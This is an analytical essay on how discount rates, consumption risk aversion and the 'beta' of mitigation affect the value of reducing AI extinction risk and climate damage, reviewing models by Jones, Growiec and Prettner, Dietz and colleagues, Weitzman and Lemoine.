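The discount rate also affects whether delaying AI to make it safer is worthwhile. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. The pause reduces the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and growth with AI is 30 percent. Pausing raises total wellbeing only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. Otherwise, the loss from delaying growth exceeds the gain from added safety.

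The post describes discount rates of 2 to 4 percent on wellbeing as roughly in line with US and British practice. But the official rates in that range, 3 percent in the United States and 3.5 percent in Britain, apply to consumption. With γ = 1 and growth of 2 percent, a consumption rate of 3.5 percent leaves only 1.5 percent for δ, the discount rate on wellbeing.

### Jones on how much to spend

In the spending paper, Jones assumes the danger comes once, at the end of a ten-year period, and asks how much people should spend each year until then. Without mitigation, the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the chance to 0.75 percent. Jones values a life at $10 million, a figure US agencies commonly use and about 180 times yearly consumption per person. His discount factor is 0.99 a year, so δ is about 1 percent,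 and he gives no reason for this choice.

With these numbers, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the danger, the share of it that spending can remove, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. He kept the discount factor fixed in every run.

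Solving his equation with other discount rates, and everything else at its default, shows how little the rate matters here.

| δ | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| −3% | 20% |
| 1% (Jones) | 16% |
| 3% | 14% |
| 5% | 11% |

In Jones's model, the whole range of δ inferred from market returns changes the answer by less than a factor of two. Jones takes the value of remaining life from the figure that agencies use, so δ affects only the ten-year wait before the danger arrives. Such figures are based on what people give up for small reductions in their own risk of dying, so they already reflect how impatient people are about their own lives. In most other models, the value of the future is a sum of discounted wellbeing, so it changes a great deal with δ.

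This works only because the default version counts people alive today and nobody else. There is no comparable price for the lives of future generations, so how much to care about them is a separate assumption that cannot be derived from the value of a statistical life. When Jones adds a modest concern for them, average spending in the simulations rises to 18.4 percent of GDP.

### Growiec and Prettner on risk and growth

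Growiec and Prettner compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI takes over the economy and growth is between 5 and 40 percent. They try δ values of 0.2, 1, 3 and 5 percent and call the range historically justified, without linking it to any market return. They say that δ may reflect impatience, short-sightedness, fear of death or a concern for fairness between generations. The range includes every δ inferred from a 7 percent return when γ is 1, 1.5 or 2, but none inferred from a 1 percent return.

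The table gives some of their results for AI growth of 30 percent. The middle columns show the highest acceptable chance that AI kills everyone immediately. The last column shows how much consumption it would be worth giving up every year, forever, to avoid certain extinction in 100 years.

| δ | Acceptable chance, γ = 1 | Acceptable chance, γ = 1.5 | Consumption worth giving up, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
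| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | almost all |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | almost all |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 27% |

The discount rate matters most when the catastrophe is far away. Raising δ from 3 to 5 percent reduces the amount worth paying from 92 to 27 percent of consumption. With γ = 1.5, AI that eventually kills everyone is worth accepting only if extinction is at least 613 years away when δ is 1 percent, 196 years when it is 3 percent and 118 years when it is 5 percent.

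The effect of δ on the acceptable risk of an immediate catastrophe depends on γ. Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk, because they care more about the growth that follows if all goes well. This is true in their results for γ = 1, where wellbeing can rise without limit. With γ = 1.5, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the acceptable risk falls from 0.28 percent to 0.08 percent as δ falls from 3 to 0.2 percent.

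Faster AI growth raises the acceptable chance too. With δ at 3 percent, increasing AI growth from 5 to 40 percent raises that chance from 9 to 53 percent when γ is 1, and from 0.11 to 0.30 percent when γ is 1.5.

Changing γ has a much larger effect than changing either δ or growth, partly because of how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. In their model, wellbeing is zero at a consumption level of 1, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000. With γ = 1.5, people are so close to the upper limit of wellbeing that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. AI growth can add almost nothing to their wellbeing, so hardly any risk is acceptable. The finding that the acceptable chance is below 0.3 percent therefore depends more on this choice of scale than on discounting.

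Their model also gives one legitimate reason for a positive δ, which is the chance of extinction from causes other than AI. A future that may not arrive should count for less, so a constant yearly chance of such extinction has the same effect as adding that chance to δ. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, including about 10 percentage points from AI. The remaining risk is less than 0.1 percent a year, so it justifies only a small part of their default 3 percent.

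Growiec and Prettner acknowledge the limitation of using a single number, γ, for both risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption over time, and they suggest preferences that separate the two. Separating them would also make it easier for a model to match both a low safe rate and a high equity return.

### GATE's consumption rate

Epoch AI built *GATE* to simulate how investment in chips and research leads to automation and growth. The model has no parameter for the chance of catastrophe, but an economist could add one to its growth path. The default discount rate is 5 percent, and users can choose anything from 3 to 7 percent. To justify these values, Epoch cites one source that recommends a social discount rate of 3.5 percent and another that reports consumption rates of 3 to 7 percent in developed countries.

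Epoch calls the parameter a consumption discount rate, but explains it as a discount on the wellbeing that consumption provides. If the 5 percent applies to wellbeing, the consumption rate also includes γ times growth, which makes it 7.9 percent when growth is 2 percent. If 5 percent is the consumption rate, δ should be about 2.1 percent. Confusing the two rates matters more for distant years. Wellbeing 30 years from now has a weight of 0.23 at 5 percent and 0.54 at 2.1 percent. A higher δ should also make people in the model invest less in AI, because the returns come later.

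Epoch chose a γ of 1.45 from studies of how people spread their consumption over time. It also cites a review that found much higher values in studies based on financial data. This gap is the equity premium puzzle again, and it is one reason to doubt that any single γ can represent both saving and risk.

### Why a wellbeing model still needs beta

A model that adds up wellbeing does not need a separate risk premium, but it can account for beta only if it includes both rich and poor futures. In the 35-year example, mitigation is worth 160 in the rich future and 40 in the stagnant one, and its value today is 40. Using the average benefit of 100 in both futures gives 62.5, which is more than 50% too high. This happens even with the right δ, because averaging removes the link between the benefit and consumption.

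The published models leave out the link between faster growth and greater danger. Jones's model and Growiec and Prettner's model both fix the growth that AI will bring if people survive, then calculate how much danger is acceptable. They repeat the calculation for other growth rates, but never combine the cases into one gamble in which faster growth comes with more danger. Jones argues that the two are correlated, but his equations set the danger independently of growth.

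Growiec and Prettner come closest to including the link. In one of their scenarios, the yearly chance of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. With γ at 1.5 or 2, AI is not worth having at any growth rate they try unless the link between consumption and extinction risk is almost zero. But this scenario still has only one path for consumption.

An economist could add beta to any of these models by assigning each possible growth rate a probability and a chance of catastrophe, then averaging wellbeing across the growth rates. This requires estimating how strongly the danger rises or falls with growth. Climate economists have had to make the same kind of estimate for climate damage, with much more data.

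## How economists estimated the climate beta

The climate beta is the beta of cutting carbon emissions. Dietz and colleagues estimated it first with a few equations they could solve by hand, then with 50,000 runs of a climate-economy model. Their work is the closest thing to a worked example for AI mitigation, because cutting emissions also costs money now and reduces a disaster whose size depends partly on economic growth.

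Economists had disagreed about the sign of this beta. Some treated growth as certain and only the severity of climate damage as uncertain, and found a negative beta. Nordhaus also let growth vary and found that the hottest futures were on average the richest, which implies a positive beta. Dietz and colleagues modeled both uncertainties together to see which has the larger effect on beta.

### A simple model of growth and warming

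Let Y be the world's total output between now and some future date, before any climate damage. Emissions are proportional to output. Warming, T, is proportional to total emissions, which climate scientists consider a good approximation over periods from a decade to centuries. Damage, D, rises with warming to the power k:

D = αT^k

Here α is the damage intensity, or how much harm a given amount of warming does. If k is 2, doubling the warming quadruples the damage. Most economists think k is greater than 1, meaning each extra degree does more harm than the one before.

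The project is a small cut in emissions, say one ton of carbon dioxide. Its benefit is the extra consumption people have at the future date because that ton was not emitted. Dietz and colleagues find beta by changing one uncertain factor slightly and dividing the percentage change in the benefit by the percentage change in consumption.

### When growth is uncertain

If only technological progress is uncertain, and it raises output without making production any cleaner, beta depends on how damage scales with the size of the economy. In the multiplicative case, a given amount of warming destroys a share D of output Y, leaving Y(1 − D). In the additive case, it destroys an amount D that doesn't depend on the size of the economy, leaving Y − D.

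If k = 2 and the economy turns out 10 percent larger than expected, emissions and warming are also 10 percent higher. Damage rises with the square of warming, so one more ton does about 10 percent more harm. In the multiplicative case, harm also grows in proportion to the economy, so the benefit of removing the ton is 21 percent higher (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). This is roughly twice the increase in consumption, so beta is about 2. In the additive case, the benefit is only 10 percent higher, so beta is about 1. For small damage, beta is about k in the multiplicative case and about k − 1 in the additive case.

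The exact formulas, with D as a share of output in both, are:

Multiplicative: β = k(1 − D) / (1 − (k + 1)D)

Additive: β = (k − 1)(1 − D) / (1 − kD)

| Damage as a share of output | k = 2, multiplicative | k = 2, additive | k = 3, multiplicative | k = 3, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.04 | 1.01 | 3.09 | 2.04 |
| 5% | 2.24 | 1.06 | 3.56 | 2.24 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 1.33 | 12.00 | 4.00 |

Dietz and colleagues approximate the additive beta by subtracting 1 from the multiplicative beta. This approximation works when damage is small, but with k = 3 and damage of 20 percent it gives 11, while their formula gives 4.

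Beta rises with damage because extra warming cancels part of the gain from growth. With k = 3 and multiplicative damage of 20 percent, a 1 percent increase in output raises consumption by only 0.25 percent. The benefit of removing a ton still rises by 3 percent, so beta is 3 divided by 0.25, or 12.

Growth uncertainty can also produce a negative beta, but only in the additive case with k below 1. Each extra degree would then do less harm than the one before, so a richer and hotter world would gain less from removing a ton.

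### When the severity of damage is uncertain

Now suppose that growth is certain, but nobody knows how much a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet or how much harm a degree of warming does. Suppose also that people expect damage of 5 percent of output, and it turns out 10 percent worse. Removing a ton is then worth 10 percent more. Damage rises from 5 to 5.5 percent of output, so consumption drops from 95 to 94.5, or by about 0.53 percent. Dividing 10 by −0.53 gives a beta of −19. The general formula is the same for additive and multiplicative damage:

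β = −(1 − D) / D

Beta is negative because of the damage channel. Its size is misleading because beta is a ratio whose denominator, the change in consumption, is tiny. Smaller damage therefore gives a more extreme beta: −99 for damage of 1 percent, compared with −4 for damage of 20 percent.

Combining a beta of −19 with the 4.8-point premium from US markets would give an absurd discount rate of about −90 percent a year. If climate damage were the only source of uncertainty, consumption would hardly vary and the premium would be close to zero. The −19 is therefore useful only as a step towards a model with several kinds of uncertainty.

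When growth and damage intensity both vary, beta is the covariance of log benefit and log consumption, divided by the variance of log consumption. With k = 2 and multiplicative damage of 5 percent, a 1 percent increase in output raises the benefit by 2 percent and consumption by about 0.9 percent. A 1 percent increase in damage intensity raises the benefit by 1 percent and lowers consumption by about 0.05 percent. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is

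2 × 0.9 × (variance of output) − 1 × 0.05 × (variance of damage intensity)

Damage intensity has to vary about six times as much as output, in percentage terms, before beta turns negative, but only about twice as much if expected damage is 20 percent of output. The sign of beta therefore depends heavily on the possible size of the disaster, and for AI the possible damage is far larger than 5 percent of output.

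### The simulation

The simple model doesn't show how much each factor varies, so Dietz and colleagues used the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model. In DICE, the economy produces output from labour and capital, and productivity grows over time. Production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and warming reduces output. Lower output leaves less to invest, so damage in one decade also makes the economy smaller in later decades.

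The economists replaced ten fixed numbers in the model with probability distributions. The last column of the table gives the effect on beta they expected before running the model.

| Uncertain factor | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected effect on beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend growth of productivity, per year | 1.6% | 0.9% | Raises |
| Shock to productivity growth, per five years | 0 | 6% | Raises |
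| Eventual world population | 10.9 billion | 1.4 billion | Lowers |
| Yearly fall in emissions per unit of output | 1.0% | 0.6% | Probably raises |
| Cost of eliminating the last ton of emissions in 2050 | $260 | $51 | Raises |
| Share of carbon absorbed by upper ocean and plants, per five years | 6.8% | 2.0% | Probably lowers |
| Climate sensitivity | 2.9°C | 1.4°C | Probably lowers |
| Damage from moderate warming (a) | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | Probably lowers |
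| Extra damage from extreme warming (b) | 0.082 | 0.028 | Probably lowers |
| Income elasticity of damage (ξ) | 1 | 0.33 | Probably raises |

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The productivity figures come from British and American data for 1820 to 2010. Each five-year period brings a new shock to growth, and about 42 percent of a shock carries over into the next period.

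The last three rows belong to the damage function, which gives damage as a share of output:

D = [1 − 1 / (1 + aT² + (bT)⁷)] × (Y/Y₀)^(ξ − 1)

Y is now output in a given year and Y₀ is output at the start. The squared term covers warming of two or three degrees, for which some damage estimates exist. The seventh-power term makes damage rise steeply at higher temperatures, for which there are almost no estimates. The income elasticity, ξ, measures how total damage grows with the economy. Damage is multiplicative at ξ = 1 and additive at ξ = 0, and Dietz and colleagues can use values in between.

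The project cuts industrial emissions of carbon dioxide by one billion tons in 2015. The atmosphere in the model holds about 3,167 billion tons that year, so the cut is small enough to treat as marginal, as the definition of beta requires. The benefit in each later year is consumption per person with the cut minus consumption per person without it.

Each of the 50,000 draws gives one level of consumption and one benefit for every future year. For each year, Dietz and colleagues take the logarithm of both and fit a straight line through the 50,000 points. The slope is that year's beta. A slope of 1 means draws with 1 percent more consumption tend to have a 1 percent larger benefit.

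Economists estimated the climate beta for two emissions paths. On the baseline path, governments do little, and cuts grow from 4 percent of industrial emissions in 2015 to 14 percent in 2100 and 54 percent in 2200. On the other path, governments try to limit warming to 2 degrees, cutting industrial emissions by 33 percent in 2015 and 100 percent by 2060.

### What drives the result

Beta is positive on both paths. On the 2-degree path, it stays between 0.9 and 1 until the simulation ends in 2230. The table shows beta on the baseline path, first with all ten factors uncertain, then with only some of them uncertain and the rest fixed at their means.

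| Uncertain factors | 2025 | 2065 | 2115 | 2165 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Shocks and climate sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Shocks, climate sensitivity and the three damage factors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Productivity shocks alone give a beta slightly above 1. When Dietz and colleagues add other factors to the shocks, only climate sensitivity makes much difference. It lowers beta more in later years, as carbon builds up and warming gets worse. On the 2-degree path, less carbon builds up, so climate sensitivity has less effect and beta does not fall. Dietz and colleagues suggest that actual emissions will probably be between the two paths, which would put beta between 0.5 and 1 for benefits two centuries away.

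Adding the factor for extreme warming to the shocks raised beta slightly, to 1.10 in 2165, although the economists had expected it to lower beta. A steeper damage function makes each ton of emissions more harmful in a rich, high-emission future, and this outweighed the loss of consumption from severe damage.

In an earlier draft, from 2015, Dietz and colleagues explain why growth has so much more influence than climate sensitivity. Both factors make the benefit of emission cuts very uncertain, but only growth has a large effect on consumption. For 2115, raising productivity growth by one standard deviation increases consumption by about 85 percent and the benefit by about 96 percent. Raising climate sensitivity by one standard deviation increases the benefit by about 97 percent but lowers consumption by only about 3 percent.

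In the same draft, beta fell from 1.15 in the first years to 0.83 in 2230 when productivity was uncertain. Removing that uncertainty lowered beta to about 0.6 at the start and −2.14 in 2180.

The published version attributes the positive beta to temporary shocks and not to uncertainty about trend growth, because adding an uncertain trend to the shocks leaves every beta in the table unchanged. But that test cannot show what an uncertain trend would do alone, and the 2015 draft found a beta close to 1 with an uncertain trend and no shocks. Either kind of uncertainty about productivity, if large, seems to be enough to produce a positive beta.

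The simulated beta of about 1 is well below the 2 or more that the simple model gives for k = 2. One likely reason is that each extra ton of carbon dioxide in DICE causes a little less warming than the one before, which offsets much of the effect of the steeper damage. Emissions also take time to build up, so a recent burst of growth makes people richer before it adds much to warming. The remaining beta comes mainly from the assumption that damage is proportional to output, which by itself gives a beta of 1.

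### From beta to a discount rate

A beta close to 1 puts the discount rate near the return on the whole economy, but Dietz and colleagues found two very different values for the premium, π. US markets over the past century give about 5 percentage points. The formula π = γσ² gives only 0.2 points, using γ = 2 and the 0.1 percent variance of consumption growth in their simulations, so the equity premium puzzle appears here too.

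The difference between the market's premium and the model's matters far more than any plausible error in beta. With a beta of 0.85 and a risk-free rate of 1.6 percent, the market premium gives a discount rate of about 5.9 percent, so an expected benefit of 100 that arrives in a century is worth about 0.3 today. The model's premium gives a rate of about 1.8 percent and a value of about 17. The 2.2-point premium that Gollier now uses for a claim on GDP gives a rate of about 3.5 percent and a value of about 3.

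Dietz and colleagues lean towards the market premium because they think the simple formula misses much of what investors fear, including fat tails and uncertainty about how the economy works. They conclude that the positive beta justifies a rate well above the risk-free one. They do not treat this as an argument against cutting emissions, because in their framework a higher beta raises the expected benefit enough to more than offset the higher rate.

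If the market premium that Dietz and colleagues use is mostly compensation for rare disasters, it does not match their beta, which they estimated from the mostly ordinary variation in the simulation. They partly acknowledge this problem, writing that economists will need a new concept of beta to deal with fat tails.

The model's premium also depends heavily on how long surprises in growth last. In the 2015 draft, with an uncertain trend, it was 0.6 points instead of 0.2. Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, examines the extreme case in which the average growth rate is uncertain and the uncertainty does not shrink over longer periods. The extra yearly return for a benefit t years away is then

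βγσ²t

where σ is the standard deviation of the average growth rate. If σ is 1 percentage point, γ is 2 and beta is 1, the premium is 0.2 points at ten years and 2 points at a hundred. Good and bad years partly cancel out over a century, but a permanently higher or lower growth rate does not. Prest calculates that in GIVE, a newer climate-economy model with persistent growth uncertainty, the premium reaches 2.7 points by 2300.

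For the 2023 version of DICE, Nordhaus and Lint Barrage assume a beta of 0.6 and a market premium of 6 points. Together these add 3.6 points to the risk-free rate at every horizon. Climate economists who agree that beta is positive can therefore disagree about the discount rate by several points.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The weakest part of the estimate is the damage function. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming multiplicative damage builds in a positive beta. They let the income elasticity of damage, ξ, vary to avoid assuming the result. But the additive case, ξ = 0, is three standard deviations below the mean, so only about 70 of the 50,000 draws would have an elasticity that low.

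The range for ξ comes from a single study by the economists David Anthoff and Richard Tol, who calculated it with another climate-economy model, FUND, rather than from measurements of actual damage. According to the 2015 draft, their elasticities ran from below −1 to above 1 across regions and types of damage. The negative values fit the economist Thomas Schelling's conjecture that poor countries' best protection against climate change may be their own development. Richer people can afford air conditioning, sea walls and better hospitals, and damage to health in particular falls as poor countries develop. This is the climate version of the wealth channel, and if it were strong, beta would be much lower.

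Growth in DICE also raises emissions by assumption, because higher productivity makes the whole economy larger without changing how clean it is. Zhou and van der Ploeg (2023), in *Structural Change and the Climate Risk Premium during the Green Transition*, split the economy into clean and dirty sectors, each with its own productivity shocks. In their model, a breakthrough in clean technology makes people richer and draws production away from the dirty sector.

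Suppose such a breakthrough raises total output by 1 percent and cuts dirty output by 4 percent, damage rises with the square of warming, and half of the warming at the later date is still avoidable. The lower dirty output reduces warming by 2 percent, which reduces the harm from one more ton by 2 percent. The larger economy raises that harm by 1 percent. The benefit of removing a ton therefore falls by about 1 percent while consumption rises by 1 percent, which gives a beta of about −1.

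Zhou and van der Ploeg find that beta can turn negative midway through the transition to clean energy if people can easily replace dirty goods with clean ones and the shocks to the two sectors are not closely related. Beta becomes positive again once the clean sector dominates. For AI, the corresponding question is whether growth comes from the dangerous systems or from safer technology that could replace them.

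Dietz and colleagues also draw the ten factors independently, so a draw with fast growth is no more likely than any other to have rapidly falling emissions per unit of output. In reality, the same technological progress might bring both. Rich futures would then be cooler than the simulation implies, which would lower beta. Independence is a convenient starting point because economists have little data for estimating such links, but it is an assumption about the relationship that beta is supposed to measure.

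Drawing the parameters independently also limits how often catastrophes occur in the simulation. With the extreme-warming factor at its mean, 6 degrees of warming destroys about 9 percent of output. With the factor three standard deviations above its mean, the same warming destroys about half of output, close to the damage Weitzman proposed. Only about 70 of the 50,000 draws have a factor at least that high, and most of those do not also have a high climate sensitivity. The simulation does allow for catastrophic damage, as Dietz and colleagues say, but a line fitted through all 50,000 draws mostly reflects the thousands in which no catastrophe happens.

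## Why some economists treat mitigation as insurance

Some climate economists compare cutting emissions to buying insurance, because the cuts would be worth most if warming makes the future poor. If this effect is strong enough, beta is negative and the discount rate should be below the risk-free rate. Others accept that beta may be positive but argue that the rate for distant benefits should still be close to the risk-free rate.

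The insurance argument is older than climate economics. In 1982 the economist Robert Lind wrote that energy research might pay off most when other investments did badly. A government would then have reason to discount the returns on that research at less than the risk-free rate.

### Models with uncertain damage and certain growth

*A portfolio approach to climate investments* (Sandsmark and Vennemo, 2007) applies Lind's argument to global warming. In its model, society divides its wealth between consumption today, a safe asset, ordinary capital and a climate asset that lowers future temperatures. Output before climate damage is certain, and the only unknown is how much harm a given amount of warming does. If the harm is severe, output is low and each degree of avoided warming is worth more. The climate asset therefore returns the most when ordinary capital returns the least, so its beta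 is negative.

Sandsmark and Vennemo also allow climate investment to make severe damage less likely, for example through better building standards. They call this self-protection, and they subtract it from the return that society should require:

required return = r_f + βπ − self-protection

Self-protection here is the percentage by which a small investment raises expected consumption. With a risk-free rate of 1 percent and a premium of 6 points, they get these results:

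| Warming | Beta | Effect of beta (points) | Effect of self-protection (points) | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | −0.004 | −0.024 | −0.009 | 0.97% |
| 2.5°C | −0.0008 | −0.005 | −0.22 | 0.78% |

At 2.5 degrees, almost all of the reduction comes from self-protection, which is unrelated to beta. Self-protection raises expected consumption, so an analyst who already counts that increase as a benefit of the project would count it twice by also lowering the rate.

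The size of this beta is also uninformative, because it depends on how much cooling one unit of money buys. Sandsmark and Vennemo measure money in billions of dollars. In trillions, the same data give a beta of −4 instead of −0.004. If beta is measured in percentage changes, the previous section's formula for uncertain damage gives about −44, using their figure for expected damage at 2.5 degrees, 2.2 percent of output. The sign is the same in every unit, but it follows from their assumptions. They treat growth as certain, so no future can be both unusually rich and unusually hot, and such futures make beta positive in other models.

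In the standard model, γ measures both risk aversion and unwillingness to shift consumption over time. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds 2 percentage points to the Ramsey rate at 2 percent growth, so a society that dislikes risk more ends up with a lower carbon price. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, separate the two preferences and find that higher risk aversion raises the carbon price. It also raises the part of the price that people pay to reduce risk, relative to the part that covers expected damage. The price starts high and falls over time, partly because people learn how severe the damage will be.

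Zhou and van der Ploeg group this model with Sandsmark and Vennemo's because in both the main uncertainty is about the climate or the damage, not growth. The finding on risk aversion therefore depends on mitigation already being insurance. More risk-averse people will pay more for an asset that pays off in bad times and less for one that pays off in good times.

In *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen argue against a falling carbon price. They argue that damage is proportional to economic activity, so the price should grow with the economy, and that learning about damage only slows the rise. The same proportionality is the main source of the positive beta in DICE.

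Litterman had made a more general case for insurance in a 2013 article for the Cato Institute. A fire insurer can set premiums from data on fires and interest rates, but nobody can credibly promise to compensate future generations for a climate catastrophe, so the price of carbon has to reflect society's dislike of risk. This argument does not show that the risk raises the price, since a risk that cannot be diversified away can have a beta of either sign.

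Howard and Schwartz also argued for a negative beta in 2022, in the debate over which discount rates US agencies should use. As with the models above, their conclusion holds only if uncertainty about the climate and its damage affects future consumption more than uncertainty about growth does. A model that leaves out growth uncertainty cannot test that condition.

### Weitzman's tail hedge

Weitzman's argument for a low rate does not need a negative beta. In *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates* (2012), he calls an investment tail-hedged if people expect it to pay something even in a catastrophe. He then asks what discount rate such an investment should have if part of its payoff rises and falls with the economy.

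Weitzman discounts the part of the benefit in year t that behaves like the economy at the equity return, r_e, and the independent part at the risk-free rate, as in the earlier example with a beta of 0.5. If s is the share of the expected benefit that behaves like the economy, the single rate r that gives the same total value satisfies

e^(−rt) = (1 − s)e^(−r_f t) + s e^(−r_e t)

The standard formula, r_f + βπ, is a weighted average of the risk-free rate and the expected market return. Weitzman's formula averages the discount factors for those rates, which are the values today of one unit paid in year t.

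Suppose a project has an expected benefit of 120, of which 100 moves with the economy and 20 is independent of it. The share s that moves with the economy is then 5/6. If the discount rate is 7 percent for that share and 1 percent for the rest, the project's initial discount rate is 6 percent.

| Years until payoff | Value today of the 100 | Value today of the 20 | Rate for the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
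| 0 | 100 | 20 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 7.4 | 2.8% |
| 200 | less than 0.001 | 2.7 | 1.9% |

The rate falls because the part that behaves like the economy loses value much faster than the safe part. It makes up five-sixths of the value of an immediate payoff, a fifth at 50 years and about 1 percent at a century. As the safe part comes to make up nearly all the value, the rate for the whole project moves slowly towards the risk-free rate. It is still 1.6 percent at 300 years.

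Letting the discount rate fall over time greatly raises the social cost of carbon. At a constant 3 percent, the cost was $21 a ton. When Weitzman had the same models rerun with a rate that starts at 3 percent and then falls according to his formula, it was $183. With a starting rate of 5 percent, it was $92, compared with $5 at a constant 5 percent.

The two formulas imply different payoffs in a collapse. Suppose a project pays 100 at the expected level of consumption, but consumption falls to 4 percent of that level. If half of the benefit is independent of the economy and the other half is proportional to consumption, the project pays 52. If the benefit has a constant beta of 0.5, it pays 20, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. A dollar is worth far more after a collapse, so this difference can largely determine the project's value.

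This fits the disaster explanation of the equity premium. If investors demand an extra 6 percentage points of return on stocks mostly because they fear a collapse, an investment whose benefits survive a collapse should not have to earn that premium.

The weak point is the assumption that part of the benefit is independent of consumption. Weitzman's suggested example is the preservation of life, whose value he treats as more or less unrelated to income. But in Jones's models of AI risk, a year of life is worth more when consumption is higher, and few economists would expect people to pay as much for safety after a collapse as before it. If safety is worth less when consumption falls, the 20 in the example is not really safe.

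The gap between the formulas also depends on the size of the premium. In the earlier example with a beta of 0.5 and a 6-point premium, a benefit a century away was worth about ten times as much under Weitzman's formula as under the standard one. With Gollier's premium of 2.2 points, a benefit of 100 a century away is worth about 20 under Weitzman's formula and 12 under the standard one. The choice of formula therefore matters much less to an economist who accepts the smaller premium.

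Nordhaus and Barrage took the standard approach in the 2023 version of DICE. Their beta of 0.5 and premium of 5 percentage points add 2.5 points to the risk-free rate at every horizon. With a risk-free rate of 1 percent, the discount rate is 3.5 percent, and an expected benefit of 100 in a century is worth about 3 today. Weitzman's formula with s = 0.5 and the same premium also gives 3.5 percent for an immediate payoff, but the rate for a payoff in a century is 1.7 percent, which makes the same benefit worth about 19. Both calculations use the same market returns and near-term exposure to the economy, and differ only in whether that exposure stays constant when consumption is very low or very high.

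### How uncertainty can raise the carbon price when beta is positive

The sign of beta does not determine whether uncertainty makes mitigation more valuable. In *The Climate Risk Premium*, Lemoine (2021) studies uncertainty about growth, warming and damage together and separates three effects on the social cost of carbon.

When growth is volatile, people want to save more as a precaution. This precautionary effect lowers the risk-free rate and makes cutting emissions more valuable, since cutting emissions is a form of saving.

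The case for treating mitigation as insurance is weaker when climate damage is proportional to consumption, because emission cuts then bring the largest benefits in futures where people are richer. This makes them a bad hedge and lowers the social cost of carbon.

Growth insurance applies when avoiding a ton of emissions does more for growth in poor futures than in rich ones. If the climate or the economy turns out to be very sensitive, past warming has already made people poor, and each ton avoided helps more than expected. Slow growth can have a similar result, because a poorer world has emitted less and a ton of carbon dioxide traps more heat when the air contains less of it. Growth insurance raises the social cost of carbon as long as γ is above 1.

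The first two effects have simple formulas. If v is the variance of future consumption divided by its squared mean, precaution raises the social cost of carbon by a proportion of about ½γ(γ + 1)v and damage scaling lowers it by about γv. The sum is

½γ(γ − 1)v

With γ = 2, precaution adds 3v and damage scaling removes 2v. The net effect is positive whenever γ is above 1, and growth insurance then adds to it. Lemoine therefore shows that uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon under the usual preferences. In his calibrated model, uncertainty raises it by more than 20 percent when he counts damage over 200 years.

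In an earlier version, which Lemoine (2015) revised in December 2016, the increase was larger, at 35 percent, from about $222 to $300 a ton. The table breaks down the effects in that version in dollars per ton, with γ = 2.

| Uncertain factor | Precaution | Damage scaling | Growth insurance | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth | +26.1 | −17.8 | +0.2 | +8.5 |
| Warming | +3.9 | −2.8 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
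| Damage | +12.7 | −10.1 | +17.1 | +19.7 |
| All three, plus weather | +488.7 | −471.1 | +61.0 | +78.5 |

Beta has the opposite sign to the sum of the damage scaling and growth insurance effects. When only damage is uncertain, the sum is +7, so beta is negative and mitigation is a hedge, as in Sandsmark and Vennemo's model. When only growth is uncertain, the sum is about −18 and beta is positive. When every factor is uncertain, the sum is −410, so beta is clearly positive in this calibration. Uncertainty still raises the social cost of carbon because the precautionary effect outweighs the negative sum.

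In *Components of the Social Cost of Carbon Under Uncertainty* (2023), Lemoine says that he cannot determine the sign of beta in general, because damage scaling and growth insurance push it in opposite directions and their sizes depend on the calibration. Other economists have nonetheless cited him as support for a negative beta. His result for the total effect of uncertainty on the social cost of carbon is more robust, but it also depends on γ. In the 2016 version, uncertainty lowered the social cost of carbon by 26 percent when γ was 0.5 and raised it by 117 percent when γ was 4.

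Growth insurance also depends on how warming responds to emissions. Lemoine notes that if warming rose linearly with the carbon dioxide in the air, uncertain growth would produce no growth insurance. Zhou and van der Ploeg treat warming as proportional to total emissions, as do Dietz and colleagues in their simple model. This difference matters little in Lemoine's calibration, where growth uncertainty alone contributes only about 24 cents of growth insurance per ton. Nearly all of the insurance comes from uncertain damage and its interaction with uncertain warming.

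Zhou and van der Ploeg give a formula that shows how far beta can rise before uncertainty lowers the carbon price. For a benefit one period away, they find that uncertainty changes its value by a proportion of about

½γ(1 + γ)σ² − βγσ²

This is positive when beta is below (1 + γ)/2, which is 1.5 when γ is 2. The DICE simulations have a beta of 1, which is below that limit.

Precaution alone does not justify a discount rate below the market's risk-free rate. Lemoine compares a model with uncertainty to the same model without it, and the safe rate is higher in the model without uncertainty. Investors' fear of bad futures is one reason that safe assets pay so little, so the market's risk-free rate already includes the precautionary effect to the extent that investors have priced it. Beta is then the only adjustment left to make, and a separate reduction for precaution would count it twice. The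 exception is a danger that investors have overlooked, which would make the proper safe rate lower than the market's.

### When beta changes sign over time

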